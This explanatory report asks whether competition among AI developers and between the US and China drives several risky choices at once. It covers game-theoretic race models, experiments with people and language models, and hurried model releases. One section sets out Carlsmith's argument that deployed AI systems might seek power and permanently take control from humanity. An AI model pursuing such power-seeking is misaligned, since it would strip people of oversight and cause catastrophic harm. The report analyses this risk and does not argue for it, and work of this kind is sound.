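# Race intensity among AI developers and states as a common cause of risky choices

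## What does it mean to call the AI race a common cause of risky choices?

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models compete for customers, staff and investment. The United States and China compete to lead the technology. Both contests are called the "AI race". A common worry is that the race makes developers reckless in several ways at once: they build AI systems that act on their own, test them less, release them sooner, and refuse to pause. If one pressure causes all four choices, they will tend to occur together, and easing that pressure would reduce them all. Slowing the race would help much less if each choice has its own cause.

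### The rivals

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. The United States has few of them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier in late November 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also training models. China has dozens of companies with competitive models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all have model families too. The food-delivery company Meituan joined them in June 2026. According to Gul, these firms compete as fiercely with each other as with foreign rivals. A Chinese developer would therefore still face a race at home if every American company stopped training models.

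How far China trails depends on the unit, but the gap looks substantial when measured in months. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months, and pointed to American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model to imitate another.

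The gap looks much smaller in percentage terms. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, although private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. These percentages can be consistent with the estimates in months, because a percentage compares two scores on the same day, while a gap in months measures how long ago the leader had the follower's score. Where the best models score close together near the top of a scale, a few points can represent most of a year. Months are the more useful unit for a question about racing, since developers fear being late.

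Averages also hide sudden jumps. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding. Until then, American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world that month. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

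The US and Chinese governments are competing in a somewhat different contest. Both have tried to speed up AI at home and to restrict the other's access to parts of the supply chain, but JPMorganChase's research centre describes Washington as betting on the most capable models and Beijing as betting increasingly on putting AI to use at scale. Most Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and charge little for them, and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that the resulting wide use helps them stay near the frontier despite a shortage of computing power. Both governments also voice alarm about AI. ABC News reported that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that hostile forces could turn AI against the country's political system, and that top Chinese leaders have called for both faster development and control of the risks.

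### Race intensity and the four choices

Race intensity is how much an actor expects to lose by being later than its rivals. For example, a newspaper with a scoop that needs one more day of checking loses little by waiting if no other paper has the story. But if the editor believes a competitor has the same tip, the editor may print the story before the checking is finished, for fear of losing the scoop.

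Under this definition, the intensity of a race depends on how much a developer or state expects to lose by being late, not on how far ahead or behind it is. A developer a year ahead might still feel an intense race if its leaders believe that whoever first reaches some level of capability will take the whole market, while two developers who are level might feel a mild one if both expect to keep their customers. Kimi K3 probably changed American expectations more in a day than it changed the balance of capability, since newer models soon overtook it. A government that mainly wants to put AI to use may expect to lose less from a late frontier model than one whose strategy depends on being first. The expected loss per month of delay is called the cost of delay.

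The four choices are these:

- Building autonomous agents. An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little human direction. Ask a chatbot about a trip to Lisbon and it lists flights. An agent buys the ticket, moves Tuesday's meeting and emails the hotel.
- Thinning safety testing, which means running fewer or shorter checks on a model before people use it. A carmaker does something similar when it skips the winter trials to save a launch date.
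- Releasing earlier than the developer would with the market to itself, as a games studio does when it ships before Christmas and fixes the bugs in January.
- Resisting a pause. A shopkeeper who would like Sundays off, but opens because the shop across the road opens, is in this position.

Less testing and earlier release overlap, since skipping tests is one way to release sooner. But either can happen without the other. A company can bring a launch forward after finishing its tests, or cut its testing staff without changing the launch date.

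### Why a shared cause changes the arithmetic

A common cause is one factor that makes several events more likely, so that they occur together more often than they would by coincidence. For example, a hard frost bursts pipes and kills car batteries. A neighbour's dead battery is therefore some evidence of burst pipes at home, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows about the frost, because neither event affects the other. In general, when two events are linked only by a common cause, the correlation between them disappears once that cause is held fixed.

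This matters for AI because arguments that the technology could end in catastrophe usually have several steps, all of which must hold. The best-known worked version is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It has six premises about the period up to 2070, with a rough probability for each:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power works in the world (65%).
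2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value of humanity's future (95%).

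The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Each of Carlsmith's figures after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, which is the correct way to multiply probabilities when the premises are not independent. People find this hard to do, and Carlsmith warns that they may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. If a reader forgets to assume premises 2 and 3 when estimating premise 4, and writes down 30% instead of 65%, the total falls to 2.4% only because the reader has left out whatever connects the premises.

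Competition is one candidate for that connection, and it appears at several points in Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith expects competition to create pressure to automate long-term projects ever more fully, which favours agents. Carlsmith also lists a perceived need to keep up with a competitor among the reasons a developer might deploy a flawed system. The main passage on competition describes a feedback loop. Safety work takes time that could go into capability, so a developer that would have been careful with a secure lead accepts more risk without one. Its rivals then accept more risk too, which puts still more pressure on the first developer. Even after accidents, developers that adopt safer methods fall behind if those methods are more expensive or perform worse. The four choices therefore map loosely onto the later steps of the argument: agents onto premise 2, thin testing and early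 release onto the deployment of flawed systems in premises 3 and 4, and resistance to a pause onto the failure to correct course in premises 4 and 5.

But Carlsmith does not claim that competition must have this effect. Drug companies also gain a lot from being first, yet they don't seem to have raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep standards up.

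A toy example shows how much a common cause can matter. Suppose the race is either intense or mild, with equal odds. In an intense race a developer makes each of the four choices with a probability of 80%, and in a mild race with a probability of 20%. Suppose also that, once the intensity of the race is settled, the choices have no further influence on one another. Each choice then has an overall probability of

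0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

An observer who saw only these 50% figures, and took the choices to be independent, would put the chance of all four at 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The true figure is

0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 0.2056,

or about 20.6%, more than three times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the intense race, where the chance of all four is 41%. If someone could make the race mild, the figure would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Each single choice would become 2.5 times less likely, but the combination would become about 130 times less likely.

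The result depends heavily on how tightly the race binds the choices. In every row below, each choice is still 50% likely overall.

| Chance of each choice in an intense race | Chance of each choice in a mild race | All four together | All four if the race becomes mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 60% | 40% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 20% | 20.6% | 0.16% |
| 90% | 10% | 32.8% | 0.01% |

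With a weak link (60% against 40%), the observer who assumed independence would have been only slightly wrong. Showing only that rivalry has some influence on each choice, which almost everyone would accept, therefore establishes very little.

The example also assumes that harm requires all four choices. If any one were enough, a common cause would make harm less likely, because the risky choices would tend to occur together, leaving more scenarios with none. With the 80% and 20% figures, the chance of at least one risky choice is 79%, compared with 94% if the choices were independent. Carlsmith's argument depends on all of its steps, so the first calculation is the relevant one for arguments of that form.

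The last column of the table rests on the stronger assumption that rivalry causes the choices and does not merely accompany them. If it only accompanied them, reducing rivalry would not change the choices, just as bringing the neighbour's battery indoors does not protect the pipes.

### Three tests

The first test is whether the choices change together when rivalry changes. The release of Kimi K3 offers a way to check this, because it abruptly changed how secure the American lead looked. If rivalry is a strong common cause, such an event should be followed by shorter testing, earlier releases, a harder push into agents and firmer opposition to a pause. These changes would not all happen at the same speed, since a launch date is easier to move than a research programme. If only launch dates move, rivalry explains the launch dates but not the other choices. Shorter testing and earlier releases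 together are weaker evidence of a common cause than they seem, because one can directly cause the other.

The second test is whether developers under the same rivalry behave alike. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete at the same frontier, so large and lasting differences in how they test or release models would suggest that something inside each company matters as well. A single careful company would not refute the claim, because even in the toy example's intense race, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three developers keeps its testing intact. Because race intensity is an expectation, a defender of the claim can always reply that the careful company felt less pressure. That reply is credible only if there is evidence, independent of the company's actions, of what its leaders expected.

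The third test is whether another factor explains the pattern better. For instance, a belief that very powerful AI is close could make companies race, but it could also make them hurry without a rival, so easing the race would leave much of the hurry in place. Ordinary demand is another candidate, since a monopolist could sell agents too. Carlsmith lists several motives for deployment besides competition, including profit, prestige, the thrill of discovery and the hope of curing diseases, and gives most weight to usefulness as a reason to expect agents at all. The most informative cases are therefore those that help separate rivalry from the other motives, such as a developer with no close competitor that still cuts its tests, or an industry like pharmaceuticals, where being first pays well and companies still run the tests.

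## What do models and experiments predict about safety in a race?

Since 2013, researchers have modeled AI races as simplified games in which each developer chooses its best response to what its rivals do. More recently, they have paid people to play such games online and had language models play them too. This work can show which assumptions lead to a race to the bottom, where rivals cut safety in response to each other's cuts, and whether the same pressure would affect several choices at once. It can't establish how Anthropic or Moonshot AI will behave.

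### Safety as a lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that much of the later work refers to. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

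In this model, each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The variable e is enmity, or how much losing to a rival hurts, and it represents race intensity. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by going just below s − Δ, because it has to make up the whole gap by cutting precautions. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, which is the chance that its own AI works. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

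(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's payoff equals its safety level, s, so it wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. It chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The runner-up could still overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because staying behind is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5).

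Halving the lead therefore has the same effect as doubling the enmity. When Kimi K3 made the American lead look smaller, a leader following this rule would have taken fewer safety precautions, even if it minded losing only as much as before. If the gap is small enough, a developer can also be careless without any hostility to its rivals.

A promise to share profits can have the same effect on safety as lower enmity between rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits, which brings the winner's and losers' payoffs closer together. Suppose firms pledge half the prize and regard giving it away as 40% as bad as a disaster. The paper's formula then multiplies enmity by 0.625. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32. The promise works only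 if the firms believe that the winner will keep it, and a winner with a very powerful AI might be hard to hold to a contract.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
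|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. With full information, this happens because the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink as more teams enter. The one exception, not shown in the table, is that extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. With capabilities spread between 0 and 5 and an enmity of 0.5, moving from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

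In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A runner-up that can see the gap knows how much safety it would have to give up to win, and the leader has to take that into account. If the model's assumptions held, this would be an argument against publishing benchmark scores. But the model assumes that each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can watch a rival and adjust.

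### The cost of delay

The model gives each team a single level of safety, so it can't separate testing from release dates or pauses. A simple calculation suggests why all three might change together.

Suppose a developer has finished a model. Releasing it today would bring an expected loss of 100, in some unit of money, from accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. Testing finds and fixes faults, so after t months the expected loss is 100e^(−t). Each month of waiting also costs the developer k, the cost of delay. The developer should keep testing until the benefit of a little more testing equals the cost of the extra time:

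100e^(−t) = k, so t = ln(100/k).

If delay costs 10 a month, the developer tests for 2.3 months and releases with a remaining expected loss of 10. If delay costs 40 a month, the developer tests for 0.9 months and the remaining expected loss is 40. Once delay costs 100 a month, the developer doesn't test at all.

The other choices depend on the same k. Raising k from 10 to 40 makes the release 1.4 months earlier. A developer that pauses alone for six months loses 240 instead of 60, and an autonomous agent that saves a month of development by working without human approval is worth 40 instead of 10. A higher k can therefore make all four choices riskier, even if no manager weighs them against each other.

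Any safeguard that takes time, such as an outside review, a staged release or a wait for a security fix, gives rivals a chance to get ahead. Other safeguards take only money. A developer can hire more people to test in parallel, or buy computing power to monitor a model after release, without moving the launch date. If racing developers cut safeguards mainly because delay helps their rivals, they should cut slow safeguards much more than expensive ones. Equal cuts to both would suggest another cause, such as a shortage of money or a lack of interest in safety.

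Some of k does not depend on rivals, since a monopolist that releases a month late also loses a month of sales. If ordinary sales account for 10 of the 40, removing every rival would lengthen testing only from 0.9 months to 2.3. In a related analysis of development speed, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of the contest from the effects of impatience and of the risk that firms impose on each other.

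Rivals can also make waiting less useful. Suppose half of the 100 would happen anyway, because a competitor's model offers the same dangerous capability. Testing can then prevent only 50e^(−t), and with the loss from delay still at 40, the best wait falls from 0.9 months to 0.2, or about a week. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) generalises this result to early access, where defenders such as software companies get a new model before the public does. The best head start shrinks towards zero as attackers find substitutes more quickly. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also sets the length of the head start by weighing the protection it gives against the loss from a later release.

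The numbers in this calculation are invented, and it assumes that a month's delay matters equally in every decision. In a real company, different people may decide how long to test and whether to build agents, and they may have quite different views of how much a month's delay matters.

### When firms can watch each other

Real developers choose repeatedly and can see some of what their rivals do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to full speed. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than full speed. The threshold represents the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared.

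There is no risk while both firms are below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) may grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so the firm that is behind faces the same hazard as the leader, even though only the leader's position determines it.

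Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh focus on two equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither firm would want to abandon alone. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader at or not too far above the threshold slows down or stops until its rival catches up, and then both advance together at the same speed as the threshold.

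| Hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The hazard in the table is a kind of average, the constant rate that would make racing worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual risk, which may be rising.

The limits depend on how much profit growth a firm gains from speed. A firm at full speed gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that keeps to the threshold. If both firms race, each unit of capability adds only α − β to a firm's profit growth, because the rival's progress offsets some of the gain. When the hazard is smaller than the resulting gain, the firms would rather race than both keep to the threshold, even if they could trust each other completely. A firm that slows down alone loses the full α for each unit of capability it gives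 up. When the hazard exceeds that loss, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does.

When the hazard is between the two limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down against a rival that always races, and then has to resume racing, gets a payoff of 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. This loss of only about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing.

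This gives rivalry a more limited role than the simple common-cause account does. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9, and α = 2 consists of 1 from a growing market and 1 from customers taken from the rival. If competition for customers weakens so that only 0.2 comes from the rival, α falls to 1.2 and β is 0.2. The lower limit stays at 0.5, but the upper limit drops from 1 to 0.6, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard were 0.4, weaker rivalry would change nothing, because both firms would still race for the growing market. In this example, easing rivalry helps only if the firms face enough danger to themselves.

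Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but it also means that a firm gives up less by keeping to the threshold, and under the model's assumptions this second effect is larger. If safety is already too far behind, a leader may race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

The firms in this model know the hazard, but real developers disagree about it. A firm that believes the danger is low could sincerely see racing as the only sensible course, while its rival would prefer to pace.

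Pacing is harder when firms can hide their capabilities. Suppose firms see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model, some time after building it. A firm can then secretly speed up and build a lead before its rival can react. If the threshold moves at half of full speed and the lag between building and deployment is six months, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work. If the hazard can never rise above the upper limit, pacing in the middle region survives only when the lag is short enough. Pacing fails below the lower limit and survives above the upper limit, whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the evaluation organisation METR, inside companies as one way to shorten the lag.

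Their conclusion about information seems to contradict that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found ignorance safest, but developers can respond to each other in only one of the two settings. When teams choose only once, the runner-up can use information only to decide how much safety to cut. When firms choose continually, they can also use it to match each other's restraint and punish cheating. The second setting looks closer to an industry that releases new models every few months. The first might fit the end of a race, if a developer expected one breakthrough to decide the outcome before anyone could react.

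Even with repeated choices, more transparency doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. Each may also suspect that the other will never stop. If they trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, slightly faster detection can make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Detection has to be fast enough to remove the temptation to wait.

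### When developers copy success

All these models assume that developers calculate well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategies have earned the most. Two developers race through a series of steps, with a small benefit at each step and a large prize at the end. Safe development costs money, while unsafe development is faster by a factor of s but carries a risk p of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains.

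In a short race, the final prize makes up most of the payoff. Unsafe developers finish s times as fast as safe ones but lose their winnings with probability p. Two developers of the same kind share the prize, so both are better off being safe if s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. But when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one takes the whole prize. When payoffs are averaged over both kinds of opponent, safety spreads by imitation only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

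For unsafe development that is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and earns developers more than safe development. Above 78%, safety spreads without any regulation. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone, where developers would all earn more by being safe but drift towards being unsafe. The dilemma zone grows with more than two teams, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. These comparisons count only the developers' own earnings, so they don't show that fast, unsafe development below 33% would be good for anyone else.

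The length of the race matters as much as the rivals. In one set of examples, the prize is 10,000 and the benefit at each step is 4. If the race lasts 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 a step, and unsafe developers take over at a setback risk of 60%. If it lasts a million steps, with the same rivals and prize, the prize is worth 0.01 a step, and safe strategies take over at the same risk. A developer that comes to believe the finish is near could therefore become less safe without any change in the competition.

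Safety also depends on who competes with whom. In Han and colleagues' model, every developer competes with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues ran the same race on networks where a few developers have many rivals and most have few. Unsafe behaviour fell in nearly all the conditions they tried. It hardly changed on a regular grid, where every developer has the same number of rivals. They suggest that regulators might influence a whole industry through its few best-connected members.

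### The choices that the models leave out

No model here includes all four choices. Armstrong and colleagues allow one decision about safety and no way to leave the race. Han and colleagues allow only a choice between safe and unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh include a pause, but in their model safety research advances by itself, so a firm can't choose how much to test, and AI models come out after a fixed delay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats the contest between the United States and China as a two-player race, also fixes the rate at which the players learn about safety. None of these models lets a developer choose between an autonomous agent and a tool that people direct closely. They also treat the size of the winner's advantage as known, although other models treat it as uncertain.

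The models therefore each give a reason why rivalry could lower safety or discourage a pause, but they don't show that race intensity is a common cause of risky choices. To conclude that rivalry would shift decisions about testing, releases, agents and pauses together, one has to assume that a single penalty for delay affects them all, and only evidence about actual companies could justify that assumption.

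### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race like Han's. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, each playing a company competing with one other. In every round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

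Only the winner risked a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had made the unsafe choice, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had made the unsafe choice in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

After the first round, people made unsafe choices about as often with a maximum risk of 90% (56.4% of the time) as with 60% (55.8%). Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would be safer in the 90% group. The result is remarkable because someone in that group who was always unsafe, and won, would lose everything nine times out of ten. The data also didn't support the researchers' prediction that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they were unsafe.

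The 10% group did behave differently: 64.0% of its choices were unsafe. But the researchers added this group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model had predicted. So there is some sign that people respond to danger, though apparently only when it is close to negligible.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for the main predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one, as we would expect in a race to the bottom. In one of their simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move. But this is an association found after the fact, and it is weaker in the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that analysis, it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance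 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker, despite the paper's title. Being behind was associated with more unsafe choices when both players had just chosen safely, but the result was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). After a player had just made an unsafe choice, being behind tended to be associated with fewer unsafe choices. Unsafe choices also move a player ahead, which makes the relationship harder to interpret.

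More importantly, the experiment never varied competition, since everyone had one rival and the same prize. The results may suggest how people react to each other inside a race, but they can't show whether a fiercer race makes people less safe, because there was no milder race for comparison. A direct test could vary the gap between first and second prize, or have some people play against the clock with no rival. Each person's risk also fell only on themselves, unlike the shared hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so nobody had to consider harm to their rival or the public.

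### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 22% and 33%.

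The models also responded to different features of the game. Pham and colleagues measured how much each feature helped to predict a player's next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices followed the gap in progress more closely. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did. It acted unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

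It isn't clear how well the players understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven players. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing the instructions to describe a company's executive as willing to take risks, rather than cautious, raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are better evidence of how a model responds to a prompt than of how a company responds to a competitor.

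Pham and colleagues varied the number of rivals, which the experiment with people did not do. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew. But each extra player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition either.

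## Has rivalry shortened safety testing and hastened releases?

Real releases are better evidence than games about how companies respond to competition, but a hurried launch shows that a rival caused the hurry only if the rival moved first, the developer then changed its release date or its testing, and someone who knows the company connects the two. The four best-known cases from 2024 and 2025 vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

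### Four hurried releases

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards each capability requires. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began. A member of the team responsible said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was tight and that nobody wanted to repeat it.

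The team had prepared for the short week by rehearsing the tests, booking human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and agreeing with management to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. OpenAI was therefore willing to spend money on testing but not to take more time, as the cost-of-delay calculation predicts for a developer that fears being late. However, the article's witnesses blamed the launch date, and it doesn't mention any rival's move. A company can be impatient to sell a product even when it has no competitor.

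In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved said that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One current tester called the change reckless (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

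These witnesses were anonymous but close to the work. The comparison with GPT-4 is harder to interpret. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT created a mass market for chatbots. GPT-4's long testing period thus began before the current race, which fits the claim that rivalry shortened later testing. But GPT-4 was also a larger and less predictable advance than o3, and by the time of o3 OpenAI was releasing several models a year. A single before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations for the shorter testing.

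Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a weaker example of rivalry's effects than critics have suggested. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and boasted that it beat competitors by wide margins. The company did not publish a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model, until 16 April, the date on its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking a promise it made at an international summit. One of them, Lord Browne, warned of a dangerous race to deploy (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

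Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that its outside testers included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body. Google has also said that AISI received the model only after the release. The case is therefore evidence of late paperwork and a late government test, but not that Google cut its own tests. Browne was warning about where broken promises might lead, and nobody in a position to know has said that a rival caused the delay.

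The best evidence that a rival can hasten a release comes from December 2025. Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November. Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. The Verge had reported, in a story that Techyes copied, that OpenAI planned the release for later in the month but brought it forward because of pressure from competitors.

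Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, rejected part of this account. She said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week, and that the company had spent many months on the model (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Selected customers had used it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red.

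Both accounts could be largely true, because a company can't build a frontier model in ten days but can change a launch date. If The Verge was right, the date moved by 20 days at most. Some employees wanted more time to develop the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025), but this doesn't show that OpenAI dropped any safety tests. The memo also delayed other products, so a developer under strong pressure from a rival may hasten one release and postpone others. Altman had made a more general promise to bring releases forward that January, after DeepSeek released R1.

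### How long outside testers get

Developers rarely publish how long their own tests take, but they sometimes say how long outside testers had. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to help collect these statements for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and spot-checked the results. The table gives the main entries for testing before release. SecureBio is an organisation that tests models for biological risks.

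| Release | Model | Tester | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| February 2025 | OpenAI GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks |
| September 2025 | Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | Less than a week |
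| November 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
| November 2025 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days |
| February 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days |
| April 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show testing time shrinking steadily as the race intensified. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, and was still two weeks in November, when Gemini 3 was released. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days over the following winter. The two developers seem to have moved in opposite directions, but there are too few entries to be sure of either trend.

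The figures do show that outside testing is shorter than experts recommend. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Only the testing of GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release, comes close. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer periods would let evaluators design tests for a particular model, rerun them and fix their mistakes. They also warn that longer periods take up developers' staff time and could interfere with release schedules.

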